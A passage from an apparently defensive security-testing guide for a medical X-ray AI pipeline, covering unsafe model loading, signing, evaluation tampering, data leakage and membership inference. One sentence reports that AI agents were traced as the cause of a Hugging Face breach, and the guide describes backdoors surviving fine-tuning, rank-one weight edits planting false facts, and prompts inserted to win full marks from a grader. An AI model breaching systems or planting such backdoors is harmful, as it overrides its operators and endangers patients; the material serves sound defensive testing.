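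SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-69148* describes another flaw fixed in 3.15.0. A user could create a model version that pointed to someone else's private run and then read the files from that run. This could expose the detector's unreleased weights, and it also means that a version's link to a run does not prove that the run's owner created the version.

### Model and data files that can run code

Python's pickle format saves an object as instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call functions, including one that runs operating-system commands, so opening a malicious pickle file runs the attacker's code with the permissions of whoever opened it. On the detector's training server, the code could change labels, copy X-rays or steal a signing key. The weights in the same file could still work normally, in which case a performance test would not detect the malicious code.

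Flaws of this kind have appeared repeatedly in MONAI, an open-source medical-imaging toolkit that a manufacturer might use to train the detector. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) reported that MONAI loaded a model safely in one place but unsafely in others, such as when loading a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). Engineers often download checkpoints from public sites to save training time. OSV's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) described a data-handling function that automatically unpickled certain values.

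Image data could carry an attack too. *GHSA-WG9G-W2J2-8PGR*, an advisory copied by the security company Kodem, concerns NumPy files, which store arrays of numbers such as processed scans. MONAI's standard loader opened these files with unpickling switched on, and users could not switch it off. The detector's threat model might assume that a hospital or labelling contractor can supply false images or labels. Either could also take control of the training server by supplying a malicious NumPy file to a vulnerable version of MONAI.

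Testers should not rely on version numbers alone, as the history of one fix shows. In April 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-89gg-p5r5-q6r4* (2026) reported unsafe unpickling in a MONAI function and linked to release 1.5.2. A later advisory, reproduced in Kodem's *GHSA-QXQ5-QHX6-94QW*, reported that 1.5.2 still contained the flaw. Nobody had changed the affected file since July 2024, 18 months before that release. MONAI's *What’s new in 1.5.2* lists only one security fix, for a different problem.

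A different problem involved model bundles, which are compressed folders containing a model and its supporting files. OSV's *GHSA-9rg3-9pvr-6p27* (2026) explains that a malicious bundle could write files outside its own folder when MONAI unpacked it. MONAI had a safe unpacking function and used it for other downloads, but not for those from private repositories on NVIDIA's NGC service. OSV rates the flaw as moderate because the attacker would have to control such a repository and the victim would have to download from it.

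MONAI replaced pickle with JSON, a plain-text data format, in the affected function in version 1.6.0, which MONAI (2026) dates to 11 June. A manufacturer that installed 1.5.2 in response to the April advisory would have remained exposed for another two months. According to MONAI's *What's new in 1.6.0*, the NumPy reader now also rejects pickled content by default. However, users can turn pickle back on in the repaired function by setting the environment variable MONAI_ALLOW_PICKLE, and can enable it separately in the NumPy reader. Testers should therefore check the settings on the training server as well as the MONAI version.

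Some formats avoid the problem by storing only data. Safetensors, for example, stores named arrays of numbers with their size and type and has no way to represent a function call, so loading a weight file does not by itself run code. An attacker could still change the numbers, put malicious code in Python scripts supplied with the weights, or exploit a bug in the program that reads the file.

### Pretrained models and edited weights

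A backdoor in a pretrained model may survive fine-tuning. Goh and colleagues cite research from Anthropic in which backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. However, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. Fine-tuning may therefore remove a backdoor, but manufacturers cannot rely on it to do so.

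An attacker who can change the stored weights doesn't need any training data. The detector's last layer adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and converts the total, z, to a score, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the attacker lowers that constant, one number among millions, by 0.85, every study that used to score between 0.5 and about 0.7 falls below the threshold. This has almost the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.7.

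More precise edits are also possible. A layer of a neural network typically multiplies an input vector k by a matrix of weights W. To make the layer produce a chosen output v for that input, an attacker can replace W with:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here kᵀ is k written as a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, while any input at right angles to k produces the same output as before. The added matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. Goh and colleagues say an attacker could use Rank-One Model Editing, a more refined version of this idea, on an open language model. There, k might represent a drug and v a false statement about it.

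The 2024 weight-editing experiment described earlier showed that editing a model's weights directly could change its medical knowledge. In 2026, Goh and colleagues still listed direct editing as a risk of open models, because an edited model can keep its benchmark scores.

Goh and colleagues recommend confirming where a model came from and how it was modified, then having it independently tested for backdoors. They also argue that complex clinical cases are more likely than exam-style questions to expose a poisoned model, but they cite no experiment comparing the two. A complex case will reveal an edited fact only if the answer depends on that fact.

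For the detector, engineers should get the starting weights from the original publisher and compare their hash with one the publisher provides through a separate channel. Even files from a well-known host need checking. Hugging Face, a large public host of models, was breached in July 2026, and OpenAI traced the breach to its own AI agents. Engineers should first open the files on a computer with no patient data, passwords or network connection.

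If a supplier has modified a public model, engineers can subtract the original weights from the supplied ones. When the only change is a rank-one edit, only one layer will differ, and the rows of its difference matrix will be multiples of one another. Ordinary fine-tuning often changes many layers, which could hide such an edit. The subtraction also won't reveal a backdoor that the original publisher planted.

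Engineers can then fine-tune two versions of the detector on the same X-rays, starting from the weights of two unrelated suppliers. If one version gives much lower scores than the other to a group of positive X-rays, a radiologist should look for a mark that those images share. This comparison will reveal a backdoor only if some of the X-rays already contain the trigger.

### Signing a model

A signature lets the manufacturer detect changes made after a model left the training server. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool that signs models of any size and in any format. For the detector, the process could have five steps:

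1. **Hash every file.** The training server computes a hash for each file in the model artefact.
2. **List the hashes in a manifest.** Each entry gives a file's path and its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The path matters because an attacker might otherwise swap two genuine files, such as the settings for two hospitals.
3. **Sign the manifest.** One signature covers the whole list. NVIDIA signs each model version this way so that users verify the weights and configuration together. According to OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, the signature is a separate file, so signing does not alter the model.
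4. **Record the build inputs.** The server writes and signs a provenance record containing the hashes of the training data and starting weights, the version of the training code, the library versions and the settings. Without this record, the signature would show which account signed the model but not what went into it.
5. **Verify at promotion and at loading.** The release program checks the signature and the provenance record before it moves the alias. Any program that later loads the model checks the signature again before opening the weights, because a malicious pickle file runs its code as soon as a program opens it.

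The manufacturer can sign with its own private key or a certificate from its own system. It can also use keyless signing, in which the signer logs in and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes. Sigstore, an open-source project, provides this service and records the signatures in a log.

A verifier must check that a model's signature comes from the expected signer. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the example command for verifying a keyless signature names both the expected signer and the login service that confirmed the signer's identity. A verifier that accepted any valid signature would accept a model signed by an attacker.

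An attacker who steals a trusted signer's account can still produce a signature that passes verification. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* therefore advises signers to monitor the log for unexpected use of their identity. For the detector, a signature at 3 a.m. on a day with no training run should prompt an investigation.

As with the backdoored package described earlier, a signature from the right person confirms the model's origin and integrity but does not show that the model is safe. A signed weight file can contain malicious code if someone inserted it before the file was signed.

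### What bills of materials add

A software bill of materials helps a manufacturer check whether a new advisory affects its software. If the advisory covers MONAI 1.5.2 and the list includes that version, the manufacturer knows it needs to update. An AI bill of materials adds the training data sets, pretrained models and other parts of the machine-learning system. If a supplier discloses that a set of starting weights contained a backdoor, the manufacturer can use the AI bill of materials to find every detector version trained from those weights.

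The SBOM in an FDA submission describes the device, so it may omit software that only the developers use. The detector's engineers could train with MONAI and store models in MLflow without installing either program in a hospital. None of the vulnerabilities above would then match anything in the device's SBOM, although several could let an attacker change the model inside the device. The manufacturer should keep another SBOM for the training server, the registry and the release system.

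Both kinds of list depend on accurate entries. For each important component, the manufacturer should record the hash as well as the name and version, and the build program should refuse a package whose hash differs. This prevents someone from substituting a different file under the same version number. The hash check does not help if the genuine package is vulnerable, as MONAI 1.5.2 was. If a vulnerability could affect the released model, testers should install the fix in an isolated copy of the pipeline and then attempt the attack with a harmless file.

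### Tests and expected results

Testers should work in an isolated copy of the registry with the same software versions, permissions and release program as the real one. They should begin by promoting an unaltered, properly approved model. If that fails, later rejections are weak evidence that the verifier works, because one that rejects every model would also pass most of these tests.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
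|---|---|---|
| Changed byte | Changes one byte of the weights after signing | Verification fails at promotion and at loading, and no program opens the weights |
| Extra file | Adds an unsigned script to the model folder | Verification fails and the log names the script |
| Wrong signer | Signs the model with a valid certificate belonging to a test account | Verification fails because the signer is not the expected one |
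| Expired signer | Signs the model after the certificate has expired | Verification fails |
| Moved approval label | Points the alias at a version without an approval tag | The release program refuses to package the version and alerts the security team |
| Unauthorised promotion | Tries to approve a version from an engineer's account and from the training program's service account | The registry refuses both attempts, logs them and leaves the tag and alias unchanged |
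| Rollback | Points the alias at version 9, which has a valid signature but which the manufacturer has withdrawn | The release program refuses version 9 |
| Unsafe file | Submits a pickle file that would create an empty text file if it ran | The loader refuses the file, and the text file does not appear |
| False data record | Uses an ordinary account to add a data-set record to another user's run | The registry refuses, and the run's records stay the same |
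| Unavailable verification service | Blocks the connection to the service during a promotion | The promotion stops and staff receive an alert |

The result of the extra-file test depends on a verifier setting. Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option to ignore files that are not listed in the manifest. An engineer might turn it on to stop harmless temporary files from causing failures, but the verifier would then also ignore a script added by an attacker.

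A certificate used for keyless signing will nearly always have expired by the time anyone verifies the model. The verifier should therefore accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, provided that a trusted record shows when the signer made it. Testers should submit one signature made before expiry and one made afterwards, and the verifier should accept only the earlier one.

Manufacturers sometimes need to roll back to an earlier version, for instance when a new one performs badly at one hospital. The release program should allow this if two authorised people give fresh approval for a named earlier version. Testers should check that a genuine rollback works, since staff who cannot complete one in an emergency may switch off the control.

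An outage creates similar pressure to skip verification. The release program should not package an unverified model even when the service is slow to respond, and no single engineer should be able to bypass the check. Detectors already running in hospitals can keep using the models they have verified, so stopping a promotion delays an update without interrupting care.

Testers should repeat the unauthorised promotion through the web page, the programming interface and a direct database connection. The MLflow flaw in dataset records shows that a server can block one action on a run and allow another. Testers should also inspect the stored records after each attempt, as in the training-data tests.

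### A promotion that fails on its data record

Suppose the manufacturer is ready to promote version 14 of the detector. Before training, the data manager approved a set of 210,000 images and signed its manifest, whose hash begins with 7c41. Version 14 has passed its performance test with a sensitivity of 90%. The release program makes four checks before moving the alias.

| Check | Expected | Found | Result |
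|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | Hashes match the signed manifest | All match | Pass |
| Signature | Valid, from the training server's account | Valid, from that account | Pass |
| Approval | Two authorised people, neither of whom trained the model | Both approvals present | Pass |
| Training-data record | 210,000 images, hash 7c41… | 211,200 images, hash e09b… | Fail |

The release program stops and leaves the alias on version 13. The matching file hashes show that nobody has changed the model since signing, but the data manager did not approve the data set listed in the model's registry record. Someone may have trained the model on other images or falsified the record.

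Investigators can distinguish these possibilities by reading the provenance record that the training server signed. It contains the hash e09b…, so the server did train on a different set of images. If it contained 7c41…, the server would have used the approved images and the registry entry would be false. The server's logs show that the training program read from a folder of the latest images instead of the approved copy. One hospital had added 1,200 images to that folder after the data manager gave approval, and nobody had screened them.

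The extra images may be harmless, but a sensitivity of 90% in the performance test does not rule out a backdoor. If the manufacturer's authorised PCCP requires a provenance record and screening for every batch of images, releasing version 14 would also depart from the plan. The team marks the version as rejected, corrects the folder setting and trains version 15 on the approved images.

The comparison must require an exact match. The MLflow flaw could have let an attacker add a record for the approved data set to the run, alongside the genuine record of the unapproved one. A release program that only checked whether 7c41… appeared in the run would then have promoted version 14. The program should therefore read the list of data sets from the signed provenance record and reject the model if the list contains any that the data manager did not approve.

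## Testing the evaluation that decides whether a model is released

The registry checks can show that the approved files are the ones testers scored, but not that the score was right. Evaluation logic means the test data, reference labels, exclusion rules, metric code, thresholds and acceptance criteria that determine whether a model passes. Anyone who can change one of these can influence which model reaches patients without changing the model. A manufacturer should therefore treat the evaluation as a security control and test it by trying to defeat it.

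### Turning a fail into a pass

Suppose the manufacturer has raised the detector's minimum sensitivity from 85% to 90%. A new version flags 352 of the 400 positive studies, which is 88%, so it fails. Someone with access to the exclusion list then marks 12 of the 48 missed studies as unreadable. The evaluation program drops them, so the sensitivity becomes 352/388, or 90.7%, and the model passes.

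The weights, the X-rays and the metric code are unaltered, and the detector still misses those 12 patients. Excluding nine of them would have been enough, since 352/391 is just over 90%.

Someone with no intent to sabotage the evaluation can bias the score just as much as an attacker. An engineer under pressure to release a model might look again at the images it missed, honestly decide that some are too blurred to count, and never recheck the images it flagged.

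Similar changes can also block a good model. The table compares the failing version with a better one that flags 360 of 400 and barely passes.

| What someone changes | How the failing model passes | How the passing model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Replaces 8 missed studies with easy ones: 360/400 | Replaces 1 flagged study with one it misses: 359/400 |
| Reference labels | Relabels 9 missed positives as negative: 352/391 | Relabels 1 unflagged negative as positive: 360/401 |
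| Exclusion rules | Excludes 9 missed positives: 352/391 | Excludes 1 flagged positive: 359/399 |
| Metric code | Reports accuracy, 93.6%, as sensitivity | Reports the share of correct flags, 82%, as sensitivity |
| Threshold | Scores the model at 0.45 when the product uses 0.5 | Scores the model at 0.6 |
| Random seed | Picks a seed that selects easy studies | Picks a seed that selects hard ones |
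| Stored results | Changes 8 misses to flags: 360/400 | Changes 1 flag to a miss: 359/400 |

The better model scores exactly the pass mark, so altering just one study is enough to block it. If that model was meant to correct a fault with small pneumothoraces, hospitals would keep using the faulty version while engineers looked for a problem that did not exist.

A random seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and the same seed always gives the same choices. If the evaluation program scored a random half of the positive studies, the failing model would reach 90% with about 14% of seeds. Someone who could try 20 seeds would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. The simplest defence is to score every study, so there is no sample to choose.

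### When test patients appear in the training data

Train-test leakage raises a score without anyone altering the evaluation. It commonly happens when engineers split a data set by image instead of by patient. A model can then learn to recognise a particular patient's ribs or pacemaker and reproduce the label from that patient's training images.

Yagis and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Data Leakage in Brain MRI Classification Using 2D Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained models to recognise Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. An MRI scan is a stack of slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same. When the researchers put slices from the same patient in both the training and test sets, accuracy rose by between 29% and 55%, depending on the data set. They then replaced the diagnoses in one data set with random labels, which no model can predict for a new patient better than chance.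 Accuracy was about 50%, the chance level, when they split the data by patient, but about 96% when they split it by slice, because the model could recognise patients from the training set.

*Inflation of Test Accuracy Due to Data Leakage in Deep Learning-Based Classification of OCT Images* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) reports that improperly splitting the data between training and test sets raised test accuracy by 5% to 30%. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image tissue such as the retina.

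Patient overlap between the training and test sets would probably inflate the detector's results less, because two chest X-rays taken a week apart differ more than two neighbouring slices of one scan. But patients with a pneumothorax often have several X-rays in a few days, so overlap would be common if engineers split the data by image. Suppose 100 of the 400 positive test studies come from patients in the training set, and the model flags 99 of these and 261 of the other 300. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity for new patients is 87%.

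Leakage may not have caused that gap, because patients with repeated X-rays may have larger pneumothoraces that are easier to find. Engineers can check by retraining the model without the overlapping patients and scoring the same 100 studies again.

Reusing a test set causes a slower kind of leakage. A model whose true sensitivity is 88% has about a 12% chance of scoring 90% or more on 400 positive studies. If engineers submit ten such versions and release the best, the chance that at least one scores 90% or more is about 73%, assuming the results are independent. Similar models tend to miss the same studies, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still grow with each version tested. The detector's quarterly schedule makes this a practical problem. The manufacturer should log every use of the test set and replace some of the studies regularly.

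Leakage can also be deliberate. The labelling contractor in the threat model relabelled small pneumothoraces, and the evaluators' separate check on 80 small cases was meant to expose the effect on the model. If an accomplice copied those 80 test studies into the training set with their correct labels, the model could memorise them and pass the check while still missing small pneumothoraces in other patients.

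The score alone cannot show whether leakage was deliberate. An export error usually affects positive and negative studies alike and dates from one change to the splitting program. Overlap confined to the 80 studies that test a particular weakness would be much more suspicious, especially if someone added them by hand. Investigators need the history of the split lists and the access log for the test set to tell these cases apart.

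### What FDA's draft asks about test data

Keeping test data away from developers is called sequestration. In its January 2025 draft guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the controls that enforce sequestration and explain why the data provide a robust external test. It generally considers a single collection site inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The detector's test studies could come from three hospitals that supplied no training images.

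That separation is easy to lose after release. If one of the three test hospitals installs the detector and sends studies back for retraining, that hospital becomes a source of development data. The manufacturer must either block those studies or find another test hospital.

FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and what they did with equivocal or missing results. If clinicians decided the true answer, FDA asks how many took part, what their qualifications were, what information they saw, how they settled disagreements and how much their readings varied. For annotation, it asks about the annotators' expertise and instructions, and how the manufacturer checked their consistency. These details also help a security reviewer. For example, if readers normally call 1% of positive X-rays unreadable, a test set in which they called 3%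 of them unreadable needs an explanation.

FDA's advice on processing test data applies to the 12 exclusions. Developers may clean training data to improve learning, but they should process test data only in ways that represent what the model will receive in use. Any exclusion rule should match the processing built into the finished product. If the installed detector scores every X-ray, blurred or not, there is no good reason to drop blurred ones from the evaluation. If the detector rejects unreadable images, the evaluation can use the same rejection program, and the manufacturer should report how many patients it affects.

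The draft also asks manufacturers to explain how they chose thresholds, and warns against opportunistically adjusting a model based on the test data without FDA's agreement. An engineer who studies the 48 missed cases and retrains the model to catch them is using the test set for tuning, even if no test files are moved into the training data.

This guidance is meant mainly to produce reliable clinical evidence. The cited recommendations on test data would make tampering harder, but they do not include trying to tamper with the evaluation to see whether anyone notices.

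### Evaluation scripts as quality-system software

Evaluation scripts can count as quality-system software under ISO 13485. Manufacturers must validate such software before first use and, as appropriate, after changes to the software or its use. The validation effort should be proportionate to the risk.

FDA's computer software assurance guidance describes how to match effort to risk. The manufacturer identifies what the software is for, considers what would happen if it failed, chooses suitable tests and records the result. One of the guidance's examples of high process risk is software that determines whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review. The script that compares sensitivity with the pass mark therefore needs documented test cases, expected results and a named reviewer, while a script that draws exploratory graphs for engineers would need only light checking.

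Evaluation code often begins as an engineer's notebook or spreadsheet, so the duty to test it is easy to overlook. The manufacturer should list every program between the raw model scores and the release decision, including the one that removes excluded studies. It should also treat an update to a statistics library as a change, since the new version might handle missing values differently.

Validation shows that a program worked when someone tested it. To show that nobody has altered it since, the evaluation server should compare the program's hash with the validated version's before each run.

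### Separate permissions and signed criteria

No single account should be able to alter both the evidence and the decision. For the detector, clinical readers can write reference labels but cannot see the model's scores. Engineers can submit a model but cannot open the test images, labels or individual results. Maintainers of the metric code cannot edit labels or stored scores. The evaluation team can run the program but cannot change it.

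Testers should try to break each of these rules from every type of account, using an isolated copy of the system with the real permission settings. They should try to read data as well as change it, because an engineer who can see the test labels can tune a model to match them. The system passes if every attempt fails, appears in a log and leaves the stored files unchanged.

A malicious model file that runs code in the same process as the metric code might also read the labels or rewrite the results. The evaluation should therefore have two stages. In the first, the model runs without network access or labels and writes only its scores. In the second, after the model has stopped, a separate program compares the scores with the labels. To test the separation, engineers submit a harmless model that tries to open the label file and to write an empty file in the results folder. Both attempts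 should fail.

Before anyone scores a new version, the clinical lead and the quality manager should sign a file of acceptance criteria. It should contain:

- the hashes of the test list, reference labels and metric code
- the exclusion rules, and the treatment of missing or failed outputs
- the threshold, which the program must read from the model artefact that hospitals will receive
- any random seeds
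- the required results, including those for small pneumothoraces, and the rule for rounding

The file should also state whether the 90% minimum applies to the measured sensitivity or to the lower end of its confidence interval. A model that flags 360 of 400 positive cases has a measured sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 93%, so it would pass if the minimum applies to the measured value but fail if it applies to the lower end.

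A tester then changes the required sensitivity from 90% to 88% without signing the file again. The evaluation program should refuse to run. It should also refuse a correctly signed file if it was signed after the first score was recorded, since someone may have chosen the criteria to fit the result.

### Checking patient overlap

Checks for overlap between training and test data need to compare patients as well as files. Hospitals replace names with codes before export, and one patient can have different codes at different hospitals. A patient who moved from a hospital that supplied training data to one that supplied test data would then look like two people.

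The hospitals can compute a keyed code for each patient from details such as date of birth and health-record number, using a secret key that the manufacturer does not hold. Matching codes indicate the same patient without revealing a name. This method depends on the hospitals using the same identifiers and recording them accurately, so the manufacturer should also search for near-identical images.

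To measure how well the checks work, a tester can plant 60 overlaps in an isolated copy:

- 20 exact copies of training images
- 20 different X-rays from training patients, under the same patient codes
- 20 different X-rays from training patients, under new codes

The checks should find all of the first 40. The third group is harder to detect, so the manufacturer should decide beforehand what detection rate it will accept. If the checks find only 12 of the 20, the manufacturer should report that weakness and improve the matching before relying on the claim that the test set contains only new patients.

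### Recomputing the result

To recompute the result independently, someone outside the evaluation team writes a new program based on the signed criteria and runs it on the model's raw scores and a separate copy of the reference labels. This program and the original should produce the same four counts: 352 positives flagged, 48 positives missed, 80 negatives flagged and 1,520 negatives not flagged. Comparing only percentages is a weaker check, because different errors can produce the same percentage.

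This check would catch faulty arithmetic and altered labels, if the second copy of the labels is sound. It would miss altered scores, because both programs would read the same altered scores. The second team should therefore run the model again on all 2,000 studies. Running a finished model takes far less computation than training one, so there is little reason to check only a sample.

Scores may differ slightly between computers, so the team can set a tolerance, such as 0.0001, and list any study that crosses the detector's threshold because of such a difference. A score that moves from 0.31 to 0.74 is a sign of tampering or a serious software fault.

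### Accounting for every excluded case

Reconciliation starts from the signed list of 2,000 studies. Each study must be recorded as flagged, not flagged or excluded, and each exclusion needs a reason, a name and a time. In the altered evaluation, 1,988 studies were scored and 12 were excluded. The program should stop if the totals do not add up to 2,000 or if anyone excluded a study after seeing its score.

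All 12 excluded studies were positives that the model had missed. If 12 positives had been picked at random, the chance that all of them would be misses is about two in a trillion. That figure overstates the evidence against the engineer, because blurred X-rays are harder to interpret, but the exclusions still cannot be treated as random losses.

A fairer check is to mix the 12 studies with 36 that the model flagged and ask independent radiologists which are readable. The radiologists should not know the model's answers or which studies were excluded. If they can read most of the 12, the manufacturer should restore those studies.

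The manufacturer can also calculate how much the exclusions could affect the decision. Counting all 12 as misses gives 352/400, or 88%, while counting them all as flags gives 364/400, or 91%. Whether the model passes therefore depends on how the evaluators treat the excluded cases. The manufacturer should hold the model back unless the signed exclusion rule clearly covers these cases and matches the processing in the installed detector.

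### Submitting models that must fail

Engineers can test the evaluation with known-bad models, each of which has a fault that should lead the evaluation to reject it. They can make most of these models by attaching a small program to an ordinary model to alter its scores. They should submit each one through the normal process in an isolated system, using certificates that no hospital would accept.

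The examples below assume that the criteria also require the model to have a specificity of at least 90% and to flag at least 52 of the 80 small pneumothoraces.

| Model submitted | Correct result | Fault that a wrong pass would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | Fails with a sensitivity of 0% | The program ignores the new scores, perhaps by reading an old result |
| Flags everything | Fails with a specificity of 0% | The program checks only sensitivity |
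| Flags 359 of 400 positives | Fails at 89.75% | The program rounds to 90% before comparing |
| Flags 316 of 320 larger cases and 44 of 80 small ones | Fails on small cases despite 90% overall | The program omits the check on small pneumothoraces |
| Flags 352 positives and returns no score for 12 others | Fails at 352/400 | The program drops missing results |

As in the registry tests, testers should also submit a sound model and confirm that it passes. Here, that model should flag exactly 360 positives and meet every other requirement. Testers should also check why each failing model failed, since a failure caused by a missing file doesn't show whether the evaluation enforces the sensitivity rule.

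### Breaking the metric code on purpose

Known-bad models test the current evaluation. To test whether the manufacturer would notice if the evaluation program changed, an engineer makes several copies of the program, each with one deliberate error in the metric code. Other staff then run their usual validation tests on the copies without knowing what the errors are.

One copy might calculate accuracy instead of sensitivity. Another might drop studies that have no score, or reverse the positive and negative labels. A subtler copy could flag scores of 0.5 and above, whereas the detector flags only scores above 0.5.

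The last error would go unnoticed unless the validation data contained a score of exactly 0.5. The manufacturer should therefore keep an answer file of perhaps 20 invented studies, with results worked out by hand. The file should include a score on the threshold, a missing score, a legitimate exclusion and a case on which readers disagreed. If staff catch nine of ten broken programs, they should add a study that exposes the tenth and repeat the exercise.

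These exercises also test the hash check. The evaluation server should reject every altered copy before it runs, so testers need to switch the check off in the isolated system to learn whether the validation tests work without it.

### Automated graders and public benchmarks

Suppose the manufacturer adds a language model that drafts a short report for each X-ray. Many drafts could be correct, so simple metric code cannot score them. The manufacturer might use a second language model to grade them, which would make that model part of the evaluation logic.

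Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, review the use of automated graders for FDA's device centre. These graders are cheaper and faster than clinicians, but they can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or answers from the same model as the grader. Attackers can also manipulate the graders. Garcia and colleagues warn that any error in the grader carries over into the assessment of the product, and conclude that graders could complement but not replace human evaluation in safety-critical uses.

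Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. The grader catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 45 sound drafts, so it reports an error rate of 12.5%. After an update, the grader catches only 40 of the bad drafts and still flags 45 sound ones, so the reported rate falls to 8.5%. If the limit is 10%, the product now passes even though its drafts have not changed.

The manufacturer should specify the grader's version and instructions in the signed criteria and compare the grader's decisions with those of clinicians. Testers can add harmless padding to drafts, reverse the order in which the grader sees two answers, and insert a sentence asking for full marks. None of these changes should improve the grade. Testers can also submit drafts with known errors, such as one that reports a pneumothorax on the wrong side of the chest.

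Refusals need the same care as missing scores. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the outside models that devices rely on may influence refusal behaviour and output formatting. If a supplier's update makes the drafting model refuse 12 difficult X-rays and the evaluation leaves those cases out, the score can rise, as it did with the 12 unreadable studies.

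Public benchmarks are vulnerable because developers may have trained a model on the questions. Manufacturers seldom know everything in an outside model's training data, so they cannot run the overlap checks described above. Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which subtle changes to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, cut the average performance of 51 models by 39.4%. This suggests that the models had overfitted to the benchmark, though some of the new problems may also have been harder. Another study they cite found that models with good scores on MedQA's multiple-choice questions performed poorly on more complex clinical scenarios. A private test set avoids part of the problem, but only if the supplier cannot keep the questions that the manufacturer sends it.

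FDA has begun to consider these issues for generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* invites comments until 19 October 2026 on a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether independent third parties could maintain evaluation data sets or judge results. Having a third party maintain the test data would keep it out of reach of a manufacturer's own staff, but if many manufacturers shared one data set, a single leak could undermine all their evaluations.

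Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes FDA's paper as saying that expectations of independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". An LLM is a large language model, and an adjudicator decides whether an answer is correct. Innolitics sells the service of building LLM adjudicators and has long argued for them, so its enthusiasm deserves some caution. FDA may give firmer advice later, since Taylor reports that drafting guidance on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

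### A backdoor that the test set cannot reveal

The model could still contain the corner-mark backdoor described earlier even if every control works, meaning that the test patients are new, the labels are correct, nobody has excluded a case, and two teams agree on the result.

Suppose a backdoored model gives the same score as a sound one unless a study carries the mark. If no study in the test set carries it, the two models give the same scores on the whole set. Any measure calculated from those scores is also the same, so the backdoored model passes whenever the sound one does. Increasing the test set from 2,000 unmarked studies to 20,000 would not distinguish them.

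The evaluation is only slightly more likely to catch a trigger that occurs naturally. If one X-ray in 10,000 carries the trigger, there is about a 96% chance (0.9999⁴⁰⁰) that none of the 400 positive studies does. Even if one did, it would add only one error to about 40 ordinary misses, and evaluators would have little reason to single it out.

Testers can demonstrate this limit safely by planting a backdoor in a copy of the detector on an isolated system. They first run the ordinary evaluation, which the model should pass. They then add the trigger to copies of the 400 positive studies and run the evaluation again. If the detector now flags only 20 of them, the test has revealed the backdoor, but only because the testers knew which trigger to add. The threat model should therefore not list a pass on the ordinary test set as a control against backdoors.

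## Testing for leakage of patient data from training and from the model

Patient-data leakage is the disclosure of information about patients through a model, its outputs or the systems engineers use to build it. For example, a detector that passes a sound evaluation may still reveal whose X-rays were in its training data. Train-test leakage is a separate problem and may disclose no patient information.

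Patient data can leak by five routes, each of which requires different access.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker recovers | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed datasets, logs and notebooks | An account, shared folder or stray copy on a development system | The records themselves | A file contains information about an identifiable patient |
| Membership inference | The patient's record and the model's score for it | Whether the patient was in the training data | The attacker identifies members while wrongly naming very few non-members |
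| Model inversion | The model's outputs or weights, often with some facts about the patient | Typical features of a group, or a missing fact about one person | The attacker infers the fact more accurately for training patients than for similar patients outside the training data |
| Verbatim memorisation | The ability to prompt or sample a model that generates text or images | A passage or image from the training data | The output matches one training record too closely for general medical knowledge to explain |
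| Reconstruction from federated updates | One hospital's weight changes, before the server combines them | The images or records behind the changes | The result matches one of that hospital's training images better than it matches other patients' images |

### Exposed datasets, logs and notebooks

An attacker who can open a development file may be able to read patient data without knowing anything about machine learning, and engineers share these files widely in their ordinary work. A notebook, which mixes code with its results, usually keeps the results of the last run, so an engineer who shares one to show some code may also share a table of patients. A program that fails on an X-ray may write the patient's name from the file header into an error log. Version-control systems keep old copies of deleted files. Some X-rays show the patient's name in the image itself, where a text search cannot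 find it.

Removing names does not always make a record anonymous. *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of a note containing the phrase "the accident was widely reported in the press", which could identify the patient.

A flaw in the registry can make the exposure worse. The MLflow flaw that let a user read files from someone else's private run would have exposed any patient data an engineer had saved there.

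### How a modern membership test works

Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. However, a very confident score is a poor sign that an X-ray was in the training data, because some X-rays are easy for every model. An attacker needs to compare the score with how confident a model would be about the same X-ray if it had never trained on it.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, estimates this by training other models for comparison. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe it as widely regarded as the state of the art. For one of the pneumothorax detector's X-rays, it has four steps:

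1. Train many reference models on similar data, some with the X-ray and some without it.
2. Record each model's confidence p in the correct label and convert it to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)). This conversion spreads out values close to 1 and makes the scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of models trained with the X-ray, and another to the scores of models trained without it.
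4. Convert the target model's confidence in the same way, and divide its probability density under the "with" curve by its density under the "without" curve. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, call the patient a member.

Suppose the "with" scores have a mean of 3.0, the "without" scores have a mean of 1.5, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The released detector gives the correct label a confidence of 0.94, so φ is about 2.75. This value is about 20 times as likely under the "with" curve as under the "without" curve, which is strong evidence of membership.

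The same curves show how exposed the record is in general:

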